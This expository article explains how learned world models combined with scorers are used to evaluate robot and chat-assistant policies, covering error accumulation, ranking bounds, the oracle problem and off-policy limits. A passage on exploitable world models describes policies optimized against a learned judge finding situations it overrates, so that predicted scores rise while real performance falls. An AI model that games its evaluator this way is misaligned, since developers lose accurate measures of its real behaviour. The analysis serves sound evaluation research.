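# Scoring AI Policies with a Learned World Model When No Trusted Reference Exists

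## What a world-model judge is and why its scores are hard to check

A policy is a program that chooses an action from what it observes. For example, a robot arm's policy receives camera images and an instruction and returns motor commands, while an airline chat assistant's policy receives a conversation and returns the next reply. Developers want to know how well a policy works before they release it, and the simplest test is to run it many times and count the successes. Where real runs cost too much, engineers have long used a classical simulator, a hand-built program that computes an environment's behaviour from explicit rules or physics. A newer alternative is a world model, a learned model, often a video generator, that predicts what an environment will do next given its history and an action. A world-model judge combines a world model with a scorer, which is a person or a second model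 that grades the results of a policy acting inside the world model's predictions.

People use a world-model judge mostly when they can neither run the policy freely nor build a decent simulator. In those situations, few people have true scores to check the judge's scores against.

### One rollout, from first frame to score

A rollout is one run of a policy from a starting state to an end. The Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, ran policies for a two-armed tabletop robot inside a version of Google's video generator Veo that the team had fine-tuned on robot data. Each rollout starts with one real frame from each of the robot's four cameras and a typed instruction. The policy returns fifty commands for the next second of motion. Veo takes the current images and the commanded arm positions and generates the frames that the four cameras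 would record if the arms moved that way. The policy receives these frames as if they had come from the cameras and returns more motion. This repeats, without any real arm moving, until there are eight seconds of video. A person marks the video as a success or a failure, and the policy's predicted success rate is the share of successes over 80 combinations of scene and instruction.

*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes the cycle in symbols. At step t, the policy π computes an action a_t = π(o_t, s_t, l) from the observation o_t, the robot's state s_t and the instruction l. The world model then draws the predicted next observations, ô_{t+1} and onward, from a probability distribution that depends on the instruction and on the observations, states and actions so far. From the second turn on, the policy acts on predicted observations, which causes many of the problems with this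 kind of scoring.

Engineers call this arrangement closed loop because the policy reacts to what the model predicts. In open loop, the model replays actions recorded earlier, and the policy takes no part. Open loop is much easier to check because the recording supplies a real frame to compare with each predicted one. In closed loop, the real and predicted runs can diverge, since a slightly misplaced cup in one predicted frame changes where the gripper goes in the next. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) start both runs from matching conditions, with the same policy and instruction, and then let each loop run independently. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) points out that two world models can even lead the same policy to produce different action sequences.

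A world model's accuracy over one step is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy over a whole run. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) compared 57 learned simulators of a walking robot and found, in an exploratory analysis, that those with lower error one step ahead tended to have higher error a hundred steps ahead (a correlation of −0.50). The models trained to predict only one step ahead had the lowest one-step error and the highest long-run error. Errors also build up when models simulate software. In *CTE-Bench* (2026), language models predicted the responses of stateful software, whose answer to one call depends on earlier calls, and each prediction became part of the input for the next. In the median scenario the first wrong response came at the second or third call, and after ten calls at most 9.8% of scenarios were still free of error. The test is strict because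 any slip counts as an error, but a policy that deals with an online service may well act on that slip.

### World-model error and scorer error

The final score mixes errors from two sources. The world model can predict the wrong events, as in a clip from the Gemini Robotics Team where an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling a different one. The grade can also be wrong when the predicted events are right. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a judge may count an accurately predicted failure as a success. Learned scorers also miss things that better reasoning cannot recover, such as excessive force that no camera shows. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, the scorer is a strong current model, Claude Opus 5.5, but it receives only frames 0, 20 and 40 of each rollout, so it misses anything that happens and is undone between those frames.

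A little algebra shows how the errors combine. Suppose a policy succeeds in a share p of its predicted rollouts, and the scorer passes a share h of the successes and, wrongly, a share f of the failures. The judge then reports

h·p + f·(1 − p) = f + (h − f)·p.

If h and f are the same for every policy, and h is larger than f, the reported rate still rises with p, so the scorer shrinks the gaps between policies but preserves their order. With h = 0.8 and f = 0.1, a gap of 20 points shrinks to 14. But if the scorer mistakes one policy's typical failures for successes more often than another's, f differs between them and the order can flip. Errors in the world model and the scorer can also cancel. If a policy's real success rate is 50%, a world model that overestimates it (p = 0.62) and a strict scorer (h = 0.8, f = 0.01) together give a reported rate of 50%.

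This is a good reason to test the world model and the scorer separately, as *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) did. The paper tested the world model in open loop, replaying recorded actions and measuring how much the generated pixels, particularly those of the robot arm, differed from the recording. It tested the scorer, the language model GPT-4o, on videos with known outcomes. GPT-4o recognised 81% of the successes in one set of real robot videos and rarely labelled a failure as a success. Both tests are useful, but they don't establish how well the world model and scorer will work together. In closed loop, the policy may lead the world model into situations that no recording covers, and the scorer must then grade generated video, which has flaws that real video lacks.

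A scorer may also be less accurate on videos unlike those it was trained on. *Physical AI* reports that one fine-tuned scorer, SuccessVQA, fell from 99% balanced accuracy on its training videos to 62% on test videos that people had filmed from their own point of view. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so random guessing would score about 50%.

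### What classical simulators cannot cheaply reproduce

Writing a simulator by hand would be simpler, and people do this for some robot tasks. According to *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024), a full "digital twin" of a scene takes detailed work. Artists typically model each object's shape by hand, and somebody has to establish its centre of mass, inertia, and friction at rest and in motion. Li and colleagues did less than this, arguing that a simulator need only be realistic enough for its scores to track real ones. But their scenes contained objects that are fairly easy to simulate. Cloth, liquids and people reaching into the workspace are harder. Each new scene also needs new modelling, and the Gemini Robotics Team say that closing the visual gap between simulated and real images can take months of expert work.

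Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, makes the general case for learning the simulator instead. Yang argues that AI systems have become superhuman in areas such as games, mathematics and competition programming, where trying things out takes little time and few resources, but are held back where each action demands more. A robot moves in real time, a single action in machine-learning engineering may be a training run of several days, and a laboratory may need months to validate a result. A model trained on logs of past interactions replaces these slow, sequential trials with fast queries that run in parallel. The real world is then needed mainly for fresh data and occasional validation.

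Yang's examples extend beyond robots. For a customer-service assistant, the unpredictable part of the environment is the user, so the world model simulates the user's replies. For an AI agent that operates a computer, actions may be quick and cheap but still unacceptable on a live account, where a mistake can move someone's money. A world model can instead imitate the website's screens inside a sandbox. Yang concedes that the imitation only approximates what happens behind the screen, such as the processing of a payment, so an agent that does well on a visually identical copy may still perform poorly on the live system.

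(Yang uses "world model" for the whole apparatus: a model of dynamics, a model of reward, which is the scorer here, and a model of which tasks occur in practice. The last is easy to forget. A judge that predicts and grades perfectly will still mislead if it sets the wrong tasks.)

### A tester that nobody has tested

In classical simulation, engineers validate the simulator against physics or recorded data and measure how far it departs from reality before they use it to evaluate an unproven policy. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* that a generative world model reverses this order. The policy still needs testing, but so does the world model, which is learned and has errors that nobody has bounded.

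Hand-built testers can also be badly wrong. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a fault in the released code of LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks. In tests that changed a task's goal, the code gave the policy the old instruction and then scored it on the new goal. Well-known policies scored between 0 and 1%. When another group supplied the matching instruction, its own version of one of those policies scored between 11% and 61%, depending on the set of tasks. Somebody could read the code, find this fault and fix it, which isn't possible with a video generator because it has no such line of code to find.

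A world model learns from logs of actions chosen by an earlier policy or a human operator. When a new policy chooses different actions, the model has to extrapolate, a weakness that Oefinger and colleagues call the action-coverage gap. If the logs consist mainly of successful demonstrations, the extrapolation tends to be too optimistic. *GroundedDream* (2026) found that two world models systematically overestimated success, most of all for the weaker versions of a policy, which made weak and strong versions look more alike than they were.

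Oefinger and colleagues go further and call the gap between a generative model and reality immeasurable, because the model invents futures that no recording contains. That seems too strong as a general claim. If someone can run the real robot from the same starting point, they can measure the gap for that policy and scene, and the highest standard of evidence in Oefinger and colleagues' own scheme calls for such measurements. But extending the measurement to policies and scenes that nobody has run requires further argument.

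Software testers call this difficulty the oracle problem. A test oracle is a procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour, and one can be hard to get. Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-testable Programs* dealt with programs for which no oracle exists, or for which working out the right answer is too hard in practice. Many scientific programs are like this because people write them to find answers they don't know. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveyed the work that followed and gave the terms exact definitions. It defines an oracle as a function that accepts or rejects observed behaviour, but may give no answer in some cases. "Ground truth" is an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct.

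Barr and colleagues write that ground truth is unknowable in all but trivial cases, and that when every automatic method falls short, the last resort is a person inspecting the output. A world-model judge is an oracle in their sense, because it accepts or rejects a policy's behaviour. Checking whether it is sound or complete requires a better oracle, and people usually build the judge because they don't have one.

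### Outcomes that are costly, late or out of reach

How serious this problem is depends on why the truth is missing. In much of robotics, the obstacle is money and time. *AutoEval* (2025), a system that automates robot trials, treats trials run by people as the gold standard and calls them "oracle" evaluations. These trials are imperfect, since nobody can reset a physical scene exactly, but they can be run. Ma and colleagues cite an evaluation in which 2,500 rollouts took 100 human hours, or 25 rollouts an hour. *Physical AI* calculates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one, with the usual statistical safeguards, takes about 356 independent trials per policy. At that pace, comparing two policies takes more than 28 human hours. A laboratory can do that occasionally, but hardly for every version of every policy. It can, however, run some paired trials, in which a real and a predicted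 rollout of the same policy start from the same conditions.

In other settings the outcomes do arrive, but late or only for some policies. A drug candidate's result may come months after the decision to make it, when the policy that chose it is long out of use. A company that runs a service assistant knows how customers fared with the assistant it deployed, but has no direct evidence about the replacement it is considering. Off-policy evaluation methods estimate a new policy's performance from an old policy's logs. *Physical AI* concludes that these methods can help in choosing between policies but cannot validate behaviour that the logs don't contain.

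Researchers cannot ethically obtain some outcomes. Testing whether a robot will snatch a block from beside a person's hand, or leave broken glass on the floor, would mean setting up the accident. For this reason, the Gemini Robotics Team says that evaluating safety on hardware is often "simply infeasible." With effort, the team did obtain some of these outcomes by rebuilding dangerous scenes with props, and the real robot did what the video model had predicted. This method works only for the scenes someone rebuilds, and the team grants that such props are not fully representative.

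### What the score is for

A world-model judge can be good enough to rank policies but useless for estimating their success rates. Ranking is the least demanding use, because a bias that affects all policies alike does not change their order. Li and colleagues wanted only a ranking from their simulator. Estimating a success rate requires calibration, meaning that predicted rates match real ones in absolute value. When Quevedo and colleagues disturbed a policy with a little random noise, their judge gave it a success rate of 50% where the reference simulator gave 9%, yet it still put three levels of noise in the right order.

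A safety verdict requires even more of the judge. It concerns one policy, so a shared bias cannot cancel out in a comparison, and it often depends on rare events. Rare failures are hard to rule out even with real trials. After 50 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. The judge must also predict how the policy fails. Zhang and colleagues describe a robot that drops a cloth in the reference run but grabs the basket instead in the predicted run. Both runs fail, so the success rates agree, but the developer learns of a fault that the policy may not have. Oefinger and colleagues propose a five-level "admissibility ladder" of evidence for safety verdicts.

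Most published comparisons report two numbers. The Pearson correlation r measures how nearly the real and predicted rates lie on a straight line. With real rates x and predicted rates y, and bars for averages,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²].

Pearson's r runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line. *SimFoundry* (2026) notes that r does not directly measure whether the judge ranks the policies in the right order. It also depends on how spread out the policies are: if they all perform about equally well, small measurement errors can change r a lot. For these reasons Li and colleagues introduced the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. A pair of policies has a violation of zero if the judge and the real results agree on which is better. Otherwise, the violation is the gap between their real success rates. MMRV is the average, over all policies,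 of each policy's largest violation. A perfect score is zero, and misordering two nearly equal policies adds little to it.

Suppose three policies have real success rates of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and three judges score them as follows.

| | Real rate | Judge X | Judge Y | Judge Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Policy B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Policy C | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
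| Pearson r | | 0.86 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| MMRV | | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Policy ranked first | | B (wrong) | A (right) | A (right) |

Judge X puts one pair, A and B, in the wrong order, and their real success rates differ by 0.2. The largest violation is therefore 0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C, and the average is 0.4 / 3, or about 0.13. Judge X's correlation of 0.86 would look respectable in most papers, but a developer who trusts it will ship B and give up 20 percentage points of real success. Judge Y does worse on both measures but still ranks the best policy, A, first, because its only mistake is the order of B and C. Judge Z is perfect on both measures but reports half of every true rate, so anyone who wanted to know how often policy A works would be badly misled.

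With so few policies, a judge can also score well by luck. Three policies have only six possible orders, so random guessing would get the whole order right one time in six. *H2RBench* (2026), which compares four methods on each task, calls rank statistics on so small a set unstable and instead computes its correlations over all 16 method-task pairs together. This makes the correlation more stable, but it also lets a judge score better by predicting which tasks are hard, even if it can't predict which method is best. The real rates are also estimates. If the 0.8 and the 0.6 came from 20 trials each, the gap between them would be about 1.4 times its standard error, so judge X might have been right about the one pair it seemed to get wrong.

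## What mathematics says about ranking policies with a wrong model

Judge Z, the invented judge whose scores are half of every true success rate, still puts three policies in the right order. Theorems from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions over time, show when a wrong model can rank policies correctly. Others identify cases where a judge learned from logs has no basis for a ranking.

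### How one-step errors become an error in the score

The theorems usually describe an environment as a Markov decision process, which has states, actions, a reward for each step, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. A policy's value J(π) is the total reward it earns on average, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the value behaves much like the total over a ten-step run. Researchers call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon.

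Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, start from a result known as the simulation identity. Let hats mark the judge's versions of things, so that Ĵ(π) is the policy's predicted value and V̂^π(s) is its predicted value from state s onward. The judge's one-step error at state s and action a is

b^π(s, a) = r(s, a) − r̂(s, a) + γ · (E_real[V̂^π(s′)] − E_model[V̂^π(s′)]),

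where s′ is the next state, and the two averages use the real and the modelled probabilities. The first difference, between the rewards, is the scorer's error on that step. The second is the world model's error, and it counts only as far as it changes the predicted score. A shadow in the wrong place may cost nothing, while a cup two centimetres out of place may cost the whole task. The identity is then

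J(π) − Ĵ(π) = E_{d^π}[b^π(s, a)] / (1 − γ).

Here d^π is the share of time, with later steps discounted, that the policy actually spends taking each action in each state. The error in a policy's value is the average one-step error, weighted by these shares, divided by one minus the discount factor.

The proof starts with the judge's forecast of the total reward for a real run. After each real step, we correct the forecast using the actual reward and next state. Each correction averages b^π, discounted by how late it comes, and the corrections add up to the real total minus the original forecast.

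With a discount factor of 0.9, an average one-step error of 0.05 becomes a value error of 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5. If rewards run from 0 to 1 per step, the largest possible value is 10, so the judge's error is 5% of that maximum. Errors of opposite sign can also offset each other within a run, because the identity averages the signed values of b^π.

### Why shared errors cancel

To compare two policies, π and μ, write the identity for each and subtract:

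[J(π) − J(μ)] − [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(μ)] = (E_{d^π}[b^π] − E_{d^μ}[b^μ]) / (1 − γ).

The left side is the judge's error about the gap between the policies. It depends only on the difference between the judge's average one-step errors on the two policies. Suppose the true values of π and μ are 6 and 5, and the judge underrates every step of both by 0.2. With γ = 0.9, it scores them 4 and 3. Both scores are 2 points too low, but the gap is right. If the judge instead underrates π by 0.2 a step and μ by only 0.05, the scores are 4 and 4.5, so it ranks the worse policy higher.

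A judge can rank two policies correctly even if its errors on them differ. The ranking is correct whenever the amount by which the judge underrates the better policy, minus the amount by which it underrates the other, is less than the true gap between them. Judge Z's errors on its two best policies were 0.40 and 0.30, a difference of 0.10. The true gap was 0.20, so Judge Z ranked them correctly.

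Ariq and Ahmad turn the subtraction into a bound. Let c(s, a) be a pattern of error that both policies share, such as a tendency to make grasps succeed too easily. Let ε_π and ε_μ be the most by which each policy's one-step errors depart from that pattern. Then

|true gap − predicted gap| ≤ [ε_π + ε_μ + span(c) · TV(d^π, d^μ)] / (1 − γ).

The span of c is its largest value minus its smallest. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the shares of time that the two policies spend in any one set of situations. Suppose c ranges from 0 to 0.3, each policy departs from c by at most 0.01, and TV is 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the bound is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.03) / 0.1 = 0.5, so a predicted gap above 0.5 guarantees the right order. Bounding each policy's error separately would give 3.1 for each and 6.2 for the gap, on a scale that only goes up to 10.

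If the developer chooses the policy with the highest predicted score, its true score will be below that of the truly best policy by at most the same bound, applied to those two policies.

Nobody can calculate the bound from the judge alone, because c, the two ε terms and the time shares all depend on the real environment. The bound is more useful as a guide to which comparisons are likely to be reliable.

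### Where cancellation should fail

The TV term can be large even if the judge makes the same mistake for every policy. Take two airline chat assistants and a world model whose simulated customers are too patient after the assistant refuses a refund. Say the judge overrates each turn after a refusal by 0.3 and scores every other turn correctly. Half of one assistant's turns follow a refusal, and a tenth of the other's do. With γ = 0.9, the judge overrates the first assistant by 1.5 points and the second by 0.3, so its estimate of the gap between them is off by 1.2 points in favour of the assistant that refuses more refunds.

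Ariq and Ahmad therefore expect ranking to be easiest between nearby checkpoints, or saved versions of one policy in training, because these tend to visit similar states and encounter similar errors. They expect ranking to be harder between policies trained with different methods, but their own experiment, with 45 policies per task, supported this in only one of two tasks.

They also predict that optimising a policy inside the world model for high predicted scores tends to find the situations that the judge overrates. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) studies this possibility in general. It defines a model as exploitable if the model gives one policy a higher value than another whose value in the real environment is greater. It proves that, if a set of policies includes every small variation on some policy, any model is exploitable on that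 set unless it ranks the policies in their true order or gives them all the same value.

Each policy can be represented as a point in a space, where a small step changes some action probabilities slightly. At each point, one direction raises the real value fastest and another raises the predicted value fastest. If these directions differ anywhere, some small step raises one value and lowers the other, so the model misorders the policies at its two ends. If the directions are the same everywhere, the model ranks all the policies correctly. The result also holds for a set of only nearly optimal policies, so discarding bad candidates doesn't help.

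The theorem is less of a problem for a developer with only a few finished policies. Four policies make six pairs, and the theorem doesn't imply that any of the six is misordered. The policies in a misordered pair may also differ by a trivial amount. But a training algorithm that searches inside the world model moves through the kind of rich set of policies that the theorem covers.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues also work out how bad a misordering can be. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states in one step, and let rewards run from 0 to 1. A serious misordering is one where the real gap and the predicted gap both exceed ε, in opposite directions. None can occur if the effective horizon is at most

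H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2,

which is a little more than √(ε/δ). With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, this safe horizon is 11 steps. A model ten times as accurate, with δ = 0.001, extends it only to about 33. The formula assumes a perfect scorer and a finite number of states that the policy can observe fully. A robot that sees its surroundings through cameras satisfies neither condition on the states, so the formula is better as a guide to how accuracy and length trade off than as a number to rely on.

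### How error grows with rollout length

The square root comes from the way errors build up over a rollout. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the standard bound to work that Kearns and Singh published in 2002. For a run of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each, the usual form of the lemma limits the error in the total to

ε_R · H + δ · H(H − 1)/2,

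where ε_R is the largest error in a single reward. The second term grows with the square of the length because one wrong turn can spoil every reward after it. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) reaches the same contrast for another class of model: errors in predicting states can grow quadratically with length, while errors in grading the steps only add up linearly. A scorer that grades the finished rollout once, as many robot judges do, doesn't even have this linear growth.

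Lobel and Parr show that the usual form of the bound is too pessimistic for long runs. It adds new error at every step, even when the predicted run has already diverged from the real one. They instead track how much the real and predicted probabilities still overlap, which is at least (1 − δ)^t after t steps. With correct rewards, this limits the error to H − [1 − (1 − δ)^H]/δ. They also give a two-state world where the matching bound for discounted rewards is exact, so no tighter bound is possible without further assumptions about the environment.

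The same overlap argument shows that if a perfect scorer marks each run once, as a success or a failure, the predicted success rate can differ from the real one by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^H. The table gives all three limits for a world model that misplaces at most 1% of the probability at each step.

| Steps in the rollout | Error in total reward, usual bound | Error in total reward, Lobel and Parr | Error in success rate |
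|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 10 points |
| 50 | 12.3 | 10.5 | 39 points |
| 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 | 63 points |
| 500 | 1,248 | 401 | 99 points |

At 500 steps the usual bound allows an error of 1,248 in a total that can't exceed 500. These are worst cases, and a real judge may do far better. Length here means the number of predictions the model makes, not the number of seconds they cover. A rollout of eight one-second predictions, as in the Veo simulator, would have a limit of about 8 points if each prediction were still 99% right in this sense.

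Those bounds treat a predicted cup one millimetre out of place as no better than a missing cup. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, measure how far apart the real and predicted states are. Suppose each prediction adds an error of at most Δ, and one step can stretch the distance between two nearby states by a factor of at most K. If the actions are fixed in advance, the error after n steps is at most

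Δ · (1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1)).

With Δ = 1 millimetre and 50 steps, the limit is about 10 millimetres for K = 0.9, 50 millimetres for K = 1, and 1.16 metres for K = 1.1. A ball settling into a bowl has K below 1, since its starting point soon stops mattering. According to *Beyond Myopic World Models* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026), values above 1 are normal when a robot makes contact with things, because a slightly different touch can send an object somewhere else.

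Li, Xia and colleagues also measured how the error grows. On a simulated walking humanoid, the model MoSim, which feeds its predictions back into itself, had a mean squared error of 0.7 after one step, 9.3 after 16, 17.5 after 100 and 20.4 after 200. The error rose steeply and then levelled off, rather than growing exponentially throughout. Their alternative predicts the end state directly from the starting state and the whole sequence of actions. Its errors after the same numbers of steps were 0.3, 1.9, 5.8 and 7.8.

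That is a large improvement, but a closed-loop judge can't use it for a whole rollout, because a model that jumps to the end never produces the intermediate observations the policy needs. The model could still jump to the end of each batch of actions that the policy commits to before its next observation.

### Situations that the logs lack

All these results take the one-step error as given. In practice, developers can measure it only in the situations their logs contain, while the simulation identity averages it over the situations that the new policy visits. Writing d^log for the logged shares of time, we can split that average in two:

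E_{d^π}[b^π] = E_{d^log}[b^π] + (E_{d^π}[b^π] − E_{d^log}[b^π]).

We can estimate the first term from held-out logs, but we can estimate the second only if those logs cover what the new policy does. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, face the same problem when training policies. Their simplest bound depends on the model's error under the new policy, but ordinary training usually controls that error only under the old one. They therefore start predicted rollouts from states in the logs and keep them short. Short rollouts are useful for training, but judging a policy usually requires predicting whether it finishes the task.

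Better training on the same logs reduces only part of the error in a policy's estimated value. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) bounds this error with two terms, one for the model's error on the logged data and one for the difference between the new policy and the logging policy. The first term grows with the square of the effective horizon when the model learns to predict one step at a time. Adversarial training, in which a second network tries to tell predicted transitions from real ones, can make that term grow only linearly, but it doesn't remove the second term.

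Logs can also mislead about actions they do contain. Suppose human operators push a drawer shut quickly only when they can see that it holds nothing fragile, and the robot's camera can't see inside. The logs will show that fast pushes break nothing. A policy that always pushes fast will break things, and a world model trained on these logs won't predict the damage. Statisticians call this hidden confounding. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, list two general requirements for using logs to predict what would happen if a policy chose an action. The history must record whatever influenced both the logged choice and the outcome, and the logs must cover the action. They consider models trained on videos of people a harder case, because nobody recorded the actions and another model has to infer them.

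### Two worlds with the same logs

An example shows how serious missing actions can be. A robot's current policy always lifts mugs by the body, while a candidate policy lifts them by the handle. In World 1 the handle is sound, but in World 2 it has a crack that no camera can see, and it usually snaps. Gripping the body works equally well in both worlds.

| Real success rate | World 1: sound handle | World 2: cracked handle |
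|---|---|---|
| Current policy, grips the body | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Candidate policy, grips the handle | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Better policy | Candidate | Current |

The logs contain only lifts by the body, so both worlds produce the same logs with the same probabilities. A judge built from the logs therefore can't differ between the worlds, except by chance. If it scores the candidate at 0.9, it is wrong by 0.8 in World 2. A score of 0.5 minimizes its worst-case error, which is then 0.4 in both worlds. Whichever policy the judge ranks first, its ranking is wrong in one of the worlds.

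More logs of the same kind don't help, and neither does a better learning method. Tests of the judge have the same limit. Prediction error on held-out logs and agreement between models trained on the same logs are both calculated from the logs, so they are the same in World 1 and World 2. A judge can pass every such test and still give the candidate a badly wrong score. No test on logs alone can establish the value or rank of a policy that acts outside them unless the tester adds an assumption that rules out one of the worlds.

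*On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) gives a more abstract version with three actions. The logs contain only the first action, which always earns 0. In one world the second action earns 1 and the third earns 0, and in the other world these rewards are swapped. Any method that learns from these logs must do badly in one of the two worlds.

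A modern video generator is trained on millions of videos, including many that show handles. This helps, but only by adding other logs and the assumption that this mug is like the mugs in them. If one handle in twenty is cracked, the generator may predict the average over all mugs well and still be wrong about the one on the table.

Trying every action now and then isn't always enough either. In *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, Jajoo (2026) constructs two worlds, each with two lanes that look identical to the policy. The first "continue" action leads to the upper lane in one world and the lower lane in the other. At each later step, the policy can continue in its lane or take a gate to a lane of its choice. A reward comes at the end with probability 1/4 in one lane and 3/4 in the other. The candidate policy always continues, so its value is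 1/4 in one world and 3/4 in the other.

The logging policy takes each action with probability at least 1/6, whatever has happened before. But a single gate erases the effect of the first step, so only runs without a gate carry information about which of the two worlds produced them. About one in 22,000 runs of 24 steps has no gate. Jajoo proves that, to have a 90% chance of identifying the right value, the best possible method needs 43 logged runs of 4 steps or 143,982 runs of 24 steps, even if it has a complete description of both worlds. If the runs come from the candidate policy instead, seven are enough at any length.

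Jajoo designed the worlds to be this hard, and ordinary tasks may be much easier. If a sensor reveals the lane after the first step, four logged runs are enough. Still, the result rules out a general guarantee based only on how often the logs contain each action. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a related limit. Even when the logs cover the relevant situations and the learner's class of value functions includes the right one, the data needed can grow with the number of states, which is enormous for camera images.

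### Assumptions that would restore an answer

The approach that needs the fewest assumptions is to report a range of possible success rates. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, consider policies that make one decision per case, and they separate out the cases where the logs provide no evidence about how the policy would perform. Suppose that in 80% of cases the candidate policy chooses actions that sometimes appear in the logs for such cases, and that it succeeds in three quarters of these, which contributes 0.60 to its success rate. The other 20% could all fail or all succeed, so its success rate is between 0.60 and 0.80. It is therefore better than a policy with a known rate of 0.55, but it could be better or worse than one with a rate of 0.70. Narrowing the range requires further assumptions.

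One possible assumption is overlap, meaning that the logging policy had some chance of taking every action the candidate would take. Developers can then reweight the logged outcomes, counting a run more heavily if the candidate was more likely than the logging policy to produce it. If the logging policy is a program that records its own probabilities, they can check overlap directly in the logged situations. Checking is much harder if human operators chose the actions, because nobody knows their probabilities. Even with overlap, reweighting may be of little use for long runs, because a run's weight is the product of the probability ratios at every step. If the candidate is twice as likely as the logging policy to take each of 20 actions in a run, that run gets a weight of about a million.

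Overlap doesn't remove hidden confounding, and developers can't rule it out from the logs. They can avoid it by collecting the logs with a program that has access only to the information the logs record. Otherwise, Yu and colleagues recommend resetting the environment and carrying out the alternative actions.

A second possible assumption is smoothness, meaning that similar situations have similar outcomes. More precisely, the success rates in two situations differ by at most a constant L times the distance between them. If a policy succeeds 80% of the time when a mug is 20 centimetres away, and L is 0.04 per centimetre, its success rate at 25 centimetres must be between 60% and 100%. The range widens with distance from the logged situations.

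Data can rule out a value of L but can't confirm it where there are no data. Khan and colleagues show this with a decision problem built from yeast measurements. With 1,000 data points, L = 2 was consistent with the fitted model in every repetition, but with 10,000 points it was consistent in only 11% of repetitions. The larger values they tried remained consistent, but L = 5 was so permissive that two cases differing by 0.2 in a single measurement, on a scale from 0 to 1, placed no limit on each other. Smoothness is also doubtful in tasks with contact, where a gripper one millimetre off may miss its hold. Assuming smoothness wouldn't settle the mug example without a way to measure the distance between a grip on the handle and a grip on the body.

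A stronger assumption is that the physics is known. If engineers know the equations that govern a task and lack only a few constants, they can estimate the constants from one set of actions and calculate the effect of another. Khan and colleagues accept that a correctly specified model can justify such extrapolation, but they call the assumption "strong and unverifiable" for models in general. That may be too pessimistic for physical systems. Engineers can weigh an object, measure its friction or load a handle until it breaks, all without running the policy. One such load test would distinguish World 1 from World 2. But these measurements check only the effects that somebody thought to include, and they require much of the work that made a classical simulator expensive. Nobody has such equations for a chat assistant's customers.

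## Experiments where the true score is known and hidden from the judge

Several research groups have tested world-model judges in environments that a computer can run exactly, such as a simulated robot or a copy of a shopping site. The environment stands in for the real world, and because it is a program, researchers can run it to find outcomes that aren't in the logs. They train a world model on logs from the environment and score some policies inside the world model. Then they run the same policies in the exact environment to see how good the scores were. In these experiments, "real" results are results from the exact environment.

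Rollouts in such an environment take very little compute, so experimenters can estimate each policy's true score from dozens of them. They can also start the real and predicted rollouts from exactly the same state, which is impossible with a physical table and cups. The drawback is that nobody needs a world-model judge in such an environment.

### Ranking 45 policies that run or walk

Ariq and Ahmad followed their mathematics with a test on two tasks from a standard set of simulated bodies. In cheetah-run, a two-legged "cheetah" has to run fast, and in walker-walk, a two-legged figure has to walk upright. For each task they used three training algorithms, ran each from three random seeds and saved five checkpoints per run, for a total of 45 policies. Their world model was five neural networks fitted to 500,000 recorded steps. They ran each policy 128 times in the world model, for 500 steps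 each time, and 50 times in the exact simulator.

| | Running | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation (Kendall's τ) | 0.962 | 0.800 |
| Selection error with 8 candidates | 0.0011 | 0.047 |
| Selection error with 32 candidates | 0.0001 | 0.083 |
| Correlation between matched audit errors | 0.007 | 0.090 |
| Decisions certified after 8 audits | 13.2% | 0% |
| Change in real return after training against the judge | −22.4 | −28.5 |
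| Change in predicted return after the same training | −4.6 | −17.5 |

Kendall's τ is the share of policy pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Forty-five policies make 990 pairs, so the judge misordered about 19 pairs on the running task and 99 on the walking task. That is far better than the worst-case bounds guarantee for 500-step rollouts. The absolute scores were less accurate, at least for walking, where real returns (total rewards) ranged from 24 to 171 and predicted returns only from 25 to 137.

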